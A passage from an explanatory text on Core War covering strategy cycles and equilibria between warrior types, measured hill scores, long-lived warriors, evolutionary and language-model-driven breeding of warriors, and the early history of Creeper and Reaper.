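Replicators also became much faster at copying. Gemini needed about five turns to copy each cell. Silk, a later replicator, starts six processes that all run the same MOV instruction, so it copies one cell per turn without a loop.

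Scanners beat replicators by giving them extra processes. The usual weapon is SPL 0, an SPL instruction that points to its own cell. A process that runs it stays there and creates a new process in the next cell. If the scanner puts JMP -1 in that next cell, the new process jumps straight back to the SPL, so processes in the trap neither leave nor die.

Suppose a replicator has 60 working processes and one more falls into the trap. In each round, the warrior runs all its processes once, and the number in the trap grows from 1 to 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each number being the sum of the previous two. By the fifteenth round the trap holds 987 processes, and the 60 working ones get less than 6 per cent of the turns. This takes about 2,400 of the 80,000 turns allowed in a battle on a standard hill. In a real battle the working processes would also multiply and die, but the scanner would normally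 set more than one trap.

The scanner then has plenty of time to overwrite the core with DATs, cell by cell, which players call a core-clear. If it had used DATs from the start, each kill would have sped up the remaining copies, which is the same problem a bomber has.

Scanners are at a disadvantage against bombers because they are usually longer, so a blind pattern of bombs hits them sooner. A bomber of four or five cells is also hard to find. The original Dwarf dropped zeros, which look like empty memory, but later versions make the search harder by dropping DATs that contain a number. A scanner looking for non-empty cells will treat each one as a possible enemy.

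Corewar Docs gives a simple scanner that can waste a lot of time on a false alarm. It checks every tenth cell, and when it finds something, it overwrites everything from there round to its own code, at two turns per cell. A stray bomb 1,000 cells ahead would set off a wipe lasting about 14,000 turns. A Dwarf that bombs every fourth cell gets round the whole core in 6,000 turns, so it will probably hit the scanner first, unless the wipe reaches Dwarf early.

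Bombers can also use SPL. According to Steven Morrell's *My First Corewar Book*, bombers were ineffective against replicators until W. Mintardjo gave one a core-clear with two passes, the first laying down SPL 0 and the second DATs. An earlier bomber, Armadillo, dropped SPL bombs and finished with a single-pass core-clear of DATs, which misses no cells. It won every battle against Wait, a simple stationary warrior. Dwarf, whose bombs miss three cells in four, won 25 per cent of its battles against Wait and drew the rest.

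### An equilibrium between the three

In the following illustrative table, the favoured type always wins and two warriors of the same type always draw. As on a hill, a win earns three points and a draw earns one.

| Points per battle for | Against a replicator | Against a bomber | Against a scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bomber | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Scanner | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If r, b and s are the shares of replicators, bombers and scanners in the population, a replicator scores r + 3b on average, a bomber b + 3s and a scanner s + 3r. These averages are equal only when each type makes up a third of the population, and every warrior then averages 4/3 points. This mix is an equilibrium because nobody can do better by switching to another type.

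Less even scores can move the equilibrium in unexpected ways. Suppose replicators win only half their battles against bombers and draw the rest, averaging 2 points to the bombers' 0.5. The new equilibrium has about 34 per cent replicators, 45 per cent bombers and 21 per cent scanners. Replicators now do worse against bombers, but their share has hardly changed. The scanners' share has fallen most, because there are more bombers to beat them.

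### Whether the cycle dies down

Away from equilibrium, the shares change. The standard equation for shares under selection is

dx/dt = x(f − F),

where x is the share of one type, f is its average score and F is the average score of the whole population. A type that scores above average grows, and one that scores below average shrinks.

Suppose a population is 50 per cent replicators, 30 per cent bombers and 20 per cent scanners. Under the table above, replicators average 1.4 points, bombers 0.9 and scanners 1.7, and the population average is 1.31. Scanners grow fastest because they have so many replicators to beat. Once scanners are common, bombers recover, and then replicators do. Morris's species in Darwin rose and fell in a similar rotation.

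The product of the three shares shows whether the rotation dies down. It is largest when the shares are equal and zero when any type has disappeared. Under the equation, the product grows at a proportional rate equal to the sum of the three types' scores minus three times the population average. At the starting shares, this rate is 4 − 3.93, or 0.07, so the product is rising and the shares are becoming more even.

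The product keeps rising because of the draws. A draw gives out two points in total and a win gives out three, so the population average is highest when the fewest battles are between warriors of the same type. This happens when the shares are equal, which makes the average 4/3. The three scores always add up to 4, so the product's growth rate stays positive until the shares reach a third each. Near that point, each full turn of the cycle is about 30 per cent as wide as the one before.

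If two warriors of the same type never draw and each wins half the time, they average 1.5 points, and every battle awards three points in total. The population average is then always 1.5 and the three scores always add up to 4.5, so the product of the three shares never changes. From the same starting shares, each type would swing between about 18 and 52 per cent of the population for ever.

Whether a cycle dies down or continues therefore depends on what happens when warriors of the same type fight each other. If they draw, a common type is at a disadvantage, because more of its battles earn only one point. Some players deliberately avoid these draws. *Strategy*, a guide on a Core War site, describes handshaking warriors, which detect when they are fighting a copy of themselves. One copy then kills itself so that the other always wins, which inflates the warrior's score.

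A real hill is also small. With 20 places, each newcomer can change a type's share by five percentage points. In the undamped case, nothing restores the shares after a chance swing, so a type can disappear, and it returns only if somebody submits another warrior of that type. In the equation, successful warriors multiply, but on a hill they don't reproduce, and the next entry is whatever a player submits.

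### Hybrids and other ways around the cycle

Players often submit hybrid programs. The most common ingredient is a modern form of Imp that runs at several points in the core at once, known as an imp ring or, with more processes, an imp spiral.

In a ring with three points, the instruction is MOV 0 2667, which copies itself 2,667 cells ahead. Three processes start at cells 0, 2,667 and 5,334. The process at 0 writes the instruction for the process at 2,667, which does the same for the one at 5,334. That process writes to cell 8,001, which in a core of 8,000 cells is cell 1, where the first process goes next. The ring therefore moves forward one cell at a time at all three points.

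A plain Imp usually turns its victim into another Imp, but an Imp ring can kill. If an enemy's only process starts executing one of the ring's trails, it moves forward one cell every turn, while the trail grows by one cell every three turns. The process soon runs off the end of the trail into an empty cell, and the enemy dies.

Players responded with imp gates. A gate keeps changing the number in one cell, so an imp arriving there sends its next copy to the wrong place. Morrell describes Mintardjo's Winter Werewolf, a bomber that turned into an imp gate at the end of its attack, as one of the first modern warriors that could compete with imp rings.

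A stone/imp combines a bomber with imps. If a replicator destroys the bomber, the imps may survive until time runs out, which turns a loss into a draw. Suppose a bomber loses 70 of 100 battles against a replicator and draws 30, for a score of 240 to 30 in the replicator's favor. If adding imps turns half of those losses into draws, the score becomes 170 to 65, because each extra draw gives the stone/imp one more point and the replicator two fewer. *Strategy* counts some stone/imps among the most successful warriors of all time.

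The other combinations also have drawbacks. A paper/imp is hard to beat but tends to draw too often. A paper/stone does better against other replicators and stone/imps, and a core-clear with imps also does well against stone/imps. In *Paper*, the player wangsawm estimates that a hybrid performs at roughly the average of its parents, so a mixture of bomber and scanner might do better against replicators but worse against pure bombers and scanners.

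A vampire writes JMP instructions into enemy code to capture the processes that run them. Both wangsawm and Morrell class vampires with scissors, but *Strategy* rates vampires as good against scanners and only average against replicators, which does not fit the cycle very well.

Warriors can also gain an advantage before the main fight. Some use a quick scan to look for the enemy in the first few turns, before the enemy has finished setting up. The scan's code lists each check separately instead of using a loop, which saves the turns a loop would spend jumping back. Many bombers copy themselves elsewhere at the start and leave the original code as a decoy. On hills that let warriors keep private memory between rounds, a warrior can switch strategies after a bad result.

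All this depends on players studying one another's work. Koenigstuhl, an archive run by Christoph Birk, ranks published warriors and lets anyone download them, so authors can test a new warrior against hundreds of rivals before releasing it. In 2023, the Core War site's *What is Core War?* announced a graph of the top 50 warriors on five Koenigstuhl hills, linking each one to the opponent that beats it by the highest score. An author who wants to beat a particular top warrior can start from that opponent.

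However, a warrior designed to beat the current leader may do badly against older ones. Kumar and colleagues address this in their breeding method by requiring each new warrior to defeat all the earlier champions together.

### Measured scores on the nano hill

The nano hill is a miniature version of the game, with 80 cells, at most five instructions per warrior, and a draw after 800 turns. For Nano Warrior (2008), a newsletter about this hill, John Metcalf took up to ten warriors from each of 11 classes and had them all fight one another. Three of the classes form a cycle. They are evolved streams (a kind of bred bomber), clear/imps (core-clears with imps added) and imp rings. These are their average scores per 100 battles:

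| Score for | Against evolved streams | Against clear/imps | Against imp rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved streams | 149 | 148 | 128 |
| Clear/imps | 126 | 124 | 121 |
| Imp rings | 146 | 108 | 108 |

Streams beat clear/imps by 148 to 126, clear/imps beat imp rings by 121 to 108, and imp rings beat streams by 146 to 128.

The scores within each class also show how often its programs draw with one another. If every battle were a draw, both sides would score 100, and each score rises by one point for every 1 per cent of battles that each side wins. Imp rings therefore draw about 84 per cent of their battles with one another, and streams only about 2 per cent. Both cases in the model resemble something on the real hill.

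A lone imp ring on a hill full of streams would beat them on average but still rank below them, because it would score 146 while the streams scored about 149 against one another. None of the other ten classes scores as much against streams as streams do themselves, so on these averages a hill made up entirely of streams would keep every other class out. But the margin over imp rings is only three points, and individual warriors vary by more than that. The actual hill in November 2008 held a mixture, including an imp ring in 45th place.

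On this hill, replicators beat scanners, which reverses one part of the usual cycle. They score 193 to 99, winning about 62 per cent of battles and losing 30 per cent. This is probably because a scanner limited to five instructions has little room for both an SPL attack and a core-clear, while the best nano replicators copy and clear in the same loop.

The hill's history followed these scores fairly closely. Streams and core-clears dominated at first. Scanners then arrived and did well against the core-clears, which disappeared as clear/imps replaced them. Replicators had been present all along with reasonable scores, but they spread only once there were plenty of scanners to beat. Metcalf expected streams and paper/clears, which combine a replicator with a core-clear, to take over. He wrote that paper/clears beat every other class, but in his table they tie with streams, at 144 each. Paper/clears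 had the highest average across all 11 classes because they scored around 200 against scanners and bombers. This advantage would have shrunk as those opponents disappeared from the hill.

### How long warriors last

Despite all this, some hand-written warriors have stayed on hills for a very long time. These are among the oldest:

| Warrior | Author | Hill's rules | Age when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
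| Son of Vain | Oversby and Pihlaja | 1994, no memory between rounds | 2,573 |
| Monster_Human_Grunt | Inversed | 1994, no memory between rounds | 2,289 |
| Thermite II | Robert Macrae | 1994 | 2,262 |
| Sphinx v2.8 | W. Mintardjo | 1988 | 2,102 |

When Monster_Human_Grunt left its hill in 2023, *What is Core War?* called it the third oldest warrior of all time. Only Son of Vain and Muddy Mouse, a bred warrior, were ahead of it.

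The oldest warriors must have scored consistently well against a changing set of opponents, because luck cannot explain ages like these. If every successful newcomer to a hill of 20 replaced a resident at random, a warrior would last about 20 successful challenges on average, and fewer than one in 28,000 would reach age 200. Monster_Human_Grunt is a stone/imp, and its ability to turn losses into draws probably helped it last, since a warrior needs only to avoid last place to survive.

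Age is a poor measure of time because it rises only when a newcomer gets onto the hill. Monster_Human_Grunt entered in January 2006 and lasted more than 17 years, averaging about 130 successful challenges a year, while Sphinx passed age 2,000 in 1993, only about two years after the first hill opened. High ages on busy and quiet hills may also reflect challengers of very different quality.

### The 2025 Nano challenge

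Warriors are hard to rank because their results depend so much on which others are competing. In 2025 the player Inversed tried a different method in a contest for nano warriors, with a first prize of $100. impomatic announced in *The Core War Nano Challenge Tournament* that entries would fight the Nash equilibrium of existing warriors. According to a comment under the announcement, these were the warriors in Koenigstuhl's nano archive as of 1 May.

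A Nash equilibrium here is a mix like the one worked out above, but drawn from hundreds of individual warriors instead of three types. No warrior in the archive can average more against the mix than the mix's own members do. A new warrior can do so if it exploits a weakness that no archived warrior exploits. The method also gives no credit for beating weak warriors outside the mix.

*Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter, gives the standard proof that an equilibrium always exists, but notes that there can be several. A different equilibrium of the same archive might therefore have ranked the entries differently.

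Inversed set the challenge and won it with Reptiloid Supremacy and Reptiloid Conspiracy. Dave Hillis came second with Smitten Atrocity. The plan was to calculate a new equilibrium afterwards, since strong entries would change the mix that later warriors had to beat.

The archive changed a good deal. Inversed's Nextratulated Sturvinator 2 was first in an earlier ranking, Koenigstuhl's *CoreWar Nano*. Warriors added between 15 and 18 June 2025 then took six of the top seven places, with the two Reptiloids first and second.

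Smitten Atrocity, the runner-up in the challenge, ranked only 16th in the Koenigstuhl archive. Koenigstuhl scores each warrior against every other, then adds its scores against the top half, the top third and so on, with a smaller weight each time. A warrior's rank therefore depends on its results against nearly 500 others, with extra weight on the leaders, whereas the challenge counted only results against the warriors in the equilibrium mix.

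## Breeding warriors by mutation and selection

Core War players improve their warriors by studying the opposition and rewriting the code. An evolver is a program that instead makes random changes to a stock of warriors, runs battles between them, and builds the next generation from the highest scorers. The warriors it breeds often contain no code for reproducing themselves, because the evolver copies them between battles. They still meet the three conditions for selection, because they vary, pass on most of their code, and leave more offspring when they score higher.

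### An evolver's loop

Most evolvers follow the same loop, which Andersen (2001), in *The Garden*, sets out in four steps:

1. Fill a pool with random programs.
2. Score each program in a series of battles.
3. Let the best programs produce offspring, with some changes, to replace weaker programs.
4. Return to step 2.

The changes come from mutation and crossover. A mutation alters part of an instruction, so MOV 0 1 might become MOV 0 6 or ADD 0 1. Crossover joins code from two parents, such as the first six instructions of one and the last four of the other. Many mutations make no difference, because a bred program often has a lot of useless code. In one of Andersen's ten-instruction warriors, only three instructions mattered.

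An evolver can score its warriors against a fixed set of hand-written opponents or against one another. The usual fixed set is the Wilkies benchmark of 12 strong warriors. A newcomer fights 100 battles against each, and its average score lies between 0 and 300. In 2001, most decent hand-written warriors scored over 100, but no bred warrior had. If the warriors fight one another instead, the number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the population, from 4,950 for a pool of 100 to 499,500 for a pool of 1,000.

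Evolvers spend nearly all their computing time on battles. The Garden, Andersen's evolver, spent over 98 per cent of its time executing warriors' instructions, and a pool of only 50 warriors took about 80 seconds per generation against the Wilkies benchmark. Bred warriors are especially slow to test against one another because their code often serves only to keep them running, so many battles last until the time limit.

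The details of mutation mattered surprisingly little. Two-thirds of the programs did not come from crossover, and for about three weeks a programming error scrambled almost all of them. The warriors still reached about 110 on Andersen's own benchmark, compared with 120 without the error. The scrambled programs supplied new instructions, and crossover carried some of those instructions into working warriors.

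### Coreworld, where nobody keeps score

An evolver's author decides what counts as success. In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) wanted to see what would happen without that decision. Their system, later known as Coreworld, had a core of 3,584 cells and room for 220 processes. No program scored points, and no outside procedure chose parents. Each time a MOV copied an instruction, it had a small chance of writing a random one instead. New processes also occasionally started at random, so activity never stopped for good.

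Running an instruction used up a resource stored in the cells around it, and the simulator gradually replaced that resource. Suppose running an instruction uses one unit, drawn from five cells that each regain 0.05 units per update. Together the cells regain 0.25 units per update, so the instruction can run only once every four updates. Many processes crowded into one place would soon run short. Rasmussen and colleagues called a core with a small supply a desert and one with a large supply a jungle.

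Hand-written programs, including some designed for Core War tournaments, died out in this environment because copying errors and stray processes broke them. Completely random cores did little better. In one jungle, after 435,000 updates, 212 of the 220 possible processes were stuck on instructions that jumped to themselves.

The most interesting results came from random cores seeded with one self-copying program, eight instructions long. Its copies soon broke down, but some still contained a working loop that repeatedly copied a single instruction. These loops changed the mixture of instructions in the core. In one jungle, two large structures made mainly of MOV and SPL instructions had formed after about 100,000 updates. By then the core held more than 800 copies of each.

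MOV and SPL instructions sustained each other. A MOV usually copied another MOV or an SPL, because these were the most common instructions nearby. An SPL started new processes, which usually landed on more MOVs and SPLs and ran them. These structures could absorb most errors because they didn't depend on an exact arrangement of instructions, whereas Gemini stops working if one important instruction is wrong. They also had no clear boundary and never made exact copies of themselves, but rebuilt the same mixture of instructions as they spread through the core.

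Nobody designed this toughness, although the researchers had supplied the copying program that started the process. The results also depended heavily on chance. Another run ended with CMP instructions in 80 per cent of the cells, and in some runs activity almost stopped after MOV had nearly disappeared. Even the successful runs stopped producing anything new after a few stages, and Rasmussen and colleagues did not claim to have achieved open-ended evolution. Tierra, a successor that also combined mutation with a shared memory, later produced parasites.

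### From random code to a tournament win

At about the same time, John Perry, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was breeding warriors for tournaments. His *Core Wars Genetics* (1992) describes the main experiments, in which each generation had 1,000 programs of up to 64 instructions. The programs fought hand-written warriors from earlier tournaments and scored points as on a hill. The top tenth became parents, and higher scorers among them were more likely to reproduce.

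These are some of the results from one run, in which QUARTER2 and WANG1 were two of the hand-written opponents:

| Generation | Battles won | Battles tied | Wins against QUARTER2 | Wins against WANG1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 8.7% | 59 | 5 |
| 6 | 17.6% | 4.9% | 401 | 28 |
| 7 | 8.5% | 12.3% | 420 | 22 |
| 10 | 21.1% | 4.9% | 549 | 24 |

The warriors' share of wins rose about a hundredfold in ten generations. They became much better at beating QUARTER2, but their results against WANG1 stopped improving after the sixth generation. They had probably evolved to exploit a weakness that only some opponents had.

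Several strategies appeared, including bombers and programs that looped on one instruction. The most elaborate warriors bombed the core with Imps and then killed the Imps that came round to their own code. These warriors went extinct within a few generations. Perry suggested that the strategy may not have been very effective, or that crossover may have destroyed it. When the evolver copied a parent, it had a 25 per cent chance of switching to the other parent after each instruction, so ten neighbouring instructions had only a 7.5 per cent chance of staying together. A high crossover rate produces new combinations quickly, but it also breaks up strategies that need many instructions to work together.

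Tournaments offered a fairer test, because the bred warriors had not trained against all the entrants. In 1989 two early bred warriors finished second and third from last, ahead of only a program with a bug. In 1990 a sixth-generation warrior finished 12th among 26 finalists and a tenth-generation one finished 16th. Perry thought that a warrior bred over hundreds or thousands of generations would have a good chance of winning.

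In October 1999, h1_36.red won a tournament. Dave Hillis had bred it with an evolver named RedRace, and corewar.info calls it the first evolved warrior to win one. For the same event Hillis bred h1_3, which has only four instructions: an SPL, two MOVs and a DJN. He posted its code again about five years later in *the battle royal between cw evolvers optimizers and handc*.

The SPL points to itself, so it produces a steady supply of new processes. The two MOVs copy instructions around the core, and the DJN usually sends each process back for another pass. The MOVs use addressing modes that increment or decrement a pointer, so they can reach a new place each time without a separate ADD. Andersen found that such modes made a large difference to breeding, because they let a random program form a useful loop with very few instructions.

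Both warriors were still competitive nine years after the tournament. In November 2008, Nano Warrior ranked h1_3 in 30th place and h1_36 in 39th on a hill of 282 published nano warriors.

### White Noise and Muddy Mouse

The best-known bred champions came from MicroGP, a program written at the Politecnico di Torino to generate tests for microprocessors. Its developers adapted it to Core War so that it could take in existing code, detect identical warriors and keep the population varied even when variety did not raise scores. *Evolving Assembly Programs*, by Corno, Sanchez Sanchez and Squillero, reports that warriors bred with MicroGP reached first place on all four main tiny hills. These hills used small cores, and one warrior lists the size as 800 cells, a tenth of the standard (Hillis, *h1_16*).

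In August 2004, a bred warrior called White Noise took first place on the tiny hill run by SAL, a server at the University of Alberta. It remained champion for nine months and defeated more than 70 human-written challengers. Its code was public throughout, so players could study it and design warriors to beat it. By May 2005 it ranked 25th among the hill's longest-lived warriors and was the only bred one on the list.

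White Noise may have been the hill's second machine-made champion, although Corno and colleagues describe it as the first. In an early August newsgroup post, *Evolved warrior KOTH at SAL tiny!*, LAchi named SledgeHammer, another warrior from the same team, as the first.

MicroGP then moved on to the even smaller nano hill. *Evolving Warriors for the Nano Core* (Sanchez Sanchez, Schillaci and Squillero, 2006) reports that MicroGP reproduced the structure of the reigning champion and also found a new strategy that relied on self-modifying code. One of its warriors, Muddy Mouse, became the second-oldest warrior in the game's history.

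Muddy Mouse passed age 2,000 in February 2007, had reached 2,275 by November 2008, and left the hill in June 2022 at age 2,447. It survived only 172 successful challenges in its last thirteen and a half years, when few new warriors were getting onto the hill. Its score ranked only 32nd out of 50 in 2008, but it stayed out of last place as its opponents changed.

Bred warriors were common on the nano hill by then. According to Nano Warrior, they held 23 of the 50 places on the hill and 40 of the 50 in its hall of fame, which lists the longest-lived warriors. The average age on the hill was 342 for bred warriors and 153 for hand-written ones. Without the oldest warrior in each group, the averages are about 254 and 86. Some of this gap may exist because evolved streams dominated the early hill and had longer to build up their ages.

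### Why small cores made it easier

Evolvers did well in small cores partly because there are fewer possible programs to search. Each of Perry's instructions took up 40 bits, so there were 2<sup>2,560</sup> possible programs of the maximum length, a number with 771 digits. John Metcalf's *1.2K Tiny Corewar Evolver* (2009) made warriors for a core of 80 cells from up to five instructions, using only MOV, SPL and DJN. With eight addressing modes and 80 possible numbers for each of an instruction's two operands, there are about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> such programs. That is still far too many to test one by one, but corewar.info says Metcalf's evolver can breed warriors good enough for the nano hill. One 28-hour run produced a warrior named Wrath of the Machines.

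In a small core, even a clumsy program will sometimes win. If a program writes to 20 cells at random and its enemy is five cells long, it has a 72 per cent chance of hitting the enemy at least once in a core of 80 cells, but only about a 1 per cent chance in a core of 8,000. Selection can only favour programs that do better than others, so an evolver can make little progress if nearly every random program scores the same.

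Battles are also much shorter on the nano hill, where the time limit is a hundredth of the standard one, so an evolver can test far more warriors in the same time. But a turn limit can be too low for the size of the core. *Evolving a warrior for Rnd9*, a player's notes on a tournament round, explains that the round allowed only 100,000 cycles, too few for a bomber firing every third turn to cover the core. The notes mention Hillis's idea for getting round this, which was to breed warriors in a small core and then see which still worked in a larger one.

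Finally, small cores suit the kinds of warrior that evolve most easily. Andersen found that most bred programs were bombers or replicators, which don't need much coordination between their parts. A good scanner has to search, recognise a target and attack it, and it is of little use if any of those parts is missing. On the nano hill, the five-instruction limit leaves human players little room for such complex code either.

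A small core does not guarantee progress, however. In the comments of *Primordial Clear*, a warrior bred for a core of 800 cells, Featherly-Bean reported that the population had stagnated after hundreds of millions of cycles and that the best it could produce was a simple core-clear.

Bred warriors can also compete in large cores. Andersen wrote in 2001 that no purely bred warrior was good enough for even the lowest place on a standard hill. A few years later, Barkley Vowk's bred warrior Machines Will Rule entered the 94nop hill, which uses a full-sized core, in second place. Christian announced the result in *Evolver rules the 94nop!!!* and asked when a bred warrior would take first. Someone replied that they hoped Vowk's Opteron processors might next produce a scanner.

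### CodeGuru and the weaknesses of champions

*Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (Maliukov, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that fought in a much larger space. The researchers used CodeGuru Xtreme, a yearly contest for high-school students that grew out of Core War. Its programs are written in the assembly language of the 8086, a real processor, and share an arena of 65,536 bytes. Each entry normally has two programs of up to 512 bytes.

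Maliukov and colleagues started from random code and bred separate opponents for 18 past winners. A program earned most of its fitness by winning, but also received small rewards for surviving longer and for writing to new parts of memory. These rewards helped selection get started, because programs that lost every battle could still differ in fitness. The researchers had noticed that without such help, programs seldom evolved to write to memory.

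Over ten runs against each winner, the bred programs averaged a score above one half against 14 of the 18. To beat the other four, the researchers added random-number routines to the building blocks. They also changed the breeding step so that it tried each mutation or crossover five times and kept the version that a statistical model predicted would score best. The average scores against these four then rose to between 0.8 and 1.

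The bred programs were often much simpler than their victims. Zorg, the 2012 winner, placed an important piece of its code at address zero and relied on it still being there later. After about 100 generations, the evolving programs had begun to overwrite that address, and the final version won about 70 per cent of its battles.

Another common tactic was to write to one byte in every 256. Only 256 such writes span the whole arena, and they must hit any unbroken stretch of code at least 256 bytes long. Most of the students' entries were longer than that. Dwarf's pattern of bombing every fifth cell works the same way, but this tactic arose through selection.

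Maliukov and colleagues also tested the bred programs against an opponent that could recognise their code. CodeGuru has an instruction that searches memory for a four-byte sequence and overwrites it. Once the bred programs were winning consistently, the researchers changed the opponent by hand so that it searched for bytes the best of them relied on. Scores fell in the next generation. They then recovered as the search eliminated the programs it recognised, and variants with different instructions but similar behaviour took over.

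Each population trained against only one winner, so its programs did not have to be good against other opponents. A program that overwrites address zero, for example, may be useless against any warrior except Zorg.

### How Digital Red Queen breeds a warrior

Digital Red Queen, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in January 2026, discourages this kind of specialisation by using a growing list of opponents. It is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The method starts with one warrior and breeds a second to beat it. Each later warrior must do well against all the earlier ones, which stay unchanged.

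A large language model, GPT-4.1 mini, replaces random mutation. It receives a short Redcode manual, a parent warrior and an instruction to change the code in ways that might improve it. The model proposes changes without seeing the results of battles, which determine which changes survive. Because it can alter several instructions together, it avoids many of the useless programs that random changes produce.

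All the battles use the standard core size and time limit. The formula for a warrior's fitness is

F = Σ (N/T) × (a/L),

where N is the number of warriors at the start, T is the number of steps and Σ means adding up over all the steps. At each step, a is 1 if the warrior is alive and 0 if it is dead, and L is the number of warriors still alive. In other words, each step has a fixed reward of N/T, which the living warriors share equally.

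Suppose one warrior kills the other a quarter of the way through a battle worth two units. They split the half unit for the first quarter, so each gets 0.25. The survivor then gets the remaining 1.5 units and finishes with 1.75, while the loser stays at 0.25. If both had survived to the end, each would have scored 1.

Under this formula, an earlier kill is worth more, whereas on a hill a win is worth the same whenever it comes. A warrior that loses slowly also scores more than one that loses at once. As in CodeGuru, selection can therefore favour small improvements before a program can win. However, the formula rewards warriors for staying alive rather than for killing, so when several champions fight together, a newcomer also benefits if they kill one another.

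Each round runs a separate breeding process called MAP-Elites, which places warriors on a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps only the best warrior in each square. A new warrior competes for a place only with one that behaves similarly, so an early success cannot take over the whole population. When Kumar and colleagues put every warrior in a single square, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

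### Specialists and generalists

The first experiment ran only a single round, breeding one specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. A warrior counts as beating another if it has the higher fitness when the two fight alone. The results were:

| Method | Human warriors |
|---|---|
| One warrior written by the model, without evolution | Beats 1.7% on average |
| Set chosen by best-of-eight sampling | Together beats 22.1% |
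| All the evolved specialists | Together beat 89.1% |
| All the evolved specialists | Together beat or tie 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist | Beats or ties 27.9% on average |

The 96.3 per cent figure, or 283 warriors out of 294, shows that the method could produce a specialist that beat or tied almost any single opponent. An opponent counted towards this figure if at least one specialist beat or tied it, and one had been trained specifically to do so. The 27.9 per cent figure is a better guide to how a specialist would do against a warrior it had not trained against.

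In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran many rounds, starting from 96 human-written warriors, and varied how many past champions each newcomer had to face. They measured a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors it could beat or tie. Average generality rose over the rounds, even when each newcomer faced only the previous champion. Training against a short but changing list of opponents therefore produced warriors that did better against opponents they had not trained on.

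When newcomers faced only the latest champion, many sets of three champions formed rock-paper-scissors cycles. When newcomers faced the full history of champions, the number of cycles fell by 77 per cent. A newcomer that beat the latest champion but lost to an older one then had less of an advantage, because both opponents were in the battle.

The most successful warriors tended to start many processes, which made them hard to kill. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over more memory did better. One of the best beat 80 per cent of the 317 human-written warriors it faced and beat or tied nearly 85 per cent. But it scored about 85 in an informal test on the Wilkies benchmark, below what Andersen considered normal for a decent hand-written warrior. Many of the 317 opponents were probably much weaker than the 12 in the benchmark.

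Kumar and colleagues say that most earlier evolvers worked only in small cores and did not scale well. Machines Will Rule is an exception. Kumar and colleagues did not include a run with ordinary random mutations in their experiments, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the language model and how much from the grid, the scoring or the computing power.

### Similar behaviour, different code

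The runs began with different warriors and never exchanged code, but their champions became more alike in behaviour. To measure this, Kumar and colleagues listed each champion's fitness against every human-written opponent. These lists varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The champions' source code did not become more alike. Kumar and colleagues compare the similar behaviour to the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately.

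The convergence was weak, did not appear in every run, and became visible only across many combined runs. If the trend continued along the fitted curve, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Champions within a single run also changed less over time, but this was partly to be expected, because adding a tenth champion to a list of nine changes the task much less than adding a second to a list of one.

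"Behaviour" here also means battle results, not tactics. Two warriors that beat the same opponents count as similar even if one is a bomber and the other a replicator. Some convergence might therefore occur just because the warriors improved, since warriors that beat nearly everyone must have similar results.

### Language models that revise their own warriors

A language model can also improve a warrior without breeding. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), models competed in six programming games, including Core War. A contest between two models lasted 15 rounds, and between rounds each model could read the results, test its program and edit it. Each model kept revising one program instead of selecting from a population.

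Yang and colleagues rated the models on their results against one another. They also had some of them climb a ladder of 264 human-written Core War warriors, ranked from weakest to strongest. To move up, a model had to win most of seven rounds against its current opponent, including the last. These are the results for four models:

| Model | Core War rating against other models | Highest position beaten on the ladder |
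|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 |

GPT-5 mini had the lowest rating of the four models but climbed the ladder furthest. Luck may explain part of this mismatch, because ladder positions are the best of five attempts, and many attempts ended when a model lost the last round after doing well in the others. The ladder also rewards a different skill, since its opponents stay the same while the model works on them, as in the single-round version of Digital Red Queen, whereas an opposing model changes its program after every round.

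The models were poor at recovering from defeat. Across all six games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of its rounds, but less than a third of the rounds right after a loss. Reading the opponent's code did not help much either. When Yang and colleagues made the code visible in Core War, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99 per cent of rounds and won slightly less often than before. GPT-5 looked in 13 per cent of rounds and won more often.

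All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Two projects from 2026 involve AI systems more directly in the game. ModelWar, an online arena created by PJ Gray, lets AI agents write warriors, challenge one another and revise their programs after seeing the results. In the other project, Stefan Kammann used a language model to help develop warriors for Koenigstuhl. *What is Core War?* announced it under the title "three crowns on the King of the Hill".

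## How viruses and worms spread, and why no program can detect them all

Everyone who entered a program in Darwin or Core War agreed to let other people's programs attack it, but most viruses and worms run on computers without the owners' permission. The first programs that travelled between computers did have permission, and they did much less harm than in the stories people tell about them.

### Creeper and Reaper

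In the story that inspired Core War, a mischievous programmer at a corporate laboratory wrote a program called Creeper, which duplicated itself every time it ran. Its copies spread through the company's network and crowded out useful work until somebody wrote Reaper to destroy them. Dewdney investigated the story and concluded that it was probably a mixture of the game Darwin and some experiments at Xerox. Creeper and Reaper were real programs, but most of the story's other details were wrong.

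Bob Thomas wrote Creeper in about 1971 at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Massachusetts that was studying how programs could share the computers on the ARPAnet. BBN's final report on this work, *Natural Communication with Computers* (Sutherland and Thomas, 1974), describes Creeper as a demonstration program that moved from computer to computer while carrying out a simple task. It showed that a running program could take its open files to another computer and continue there. The report's description does not mention copying. According to *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), Creeper would start to print a file, stop, transfer itself to another machine and start running there. It used only one machine at a time.

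Ray Tomlinson's later version sometimes copied itself. In the interview that OSnews published, Tomlinson said that the operators of the other machines were collaborators, that BBN ran the program only a few times, and that it caused no problems. He said it could have visited at most 28 machines, because only 28 ARPAnet sites used TENEX, the operating system it needed. In 1971 the limit may have been much lower, since Sutherland and Thomas count only four TENEX machines on the network when their project began.

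Reaper moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logged them out. Tomlinson had realised that a copying program with a bug might fail to notice where it had already been and go on replicating for ever. But there was no infestation to clear up, and he told an interviewer that he wrote Reaper purely for the satisfaction of having done it.

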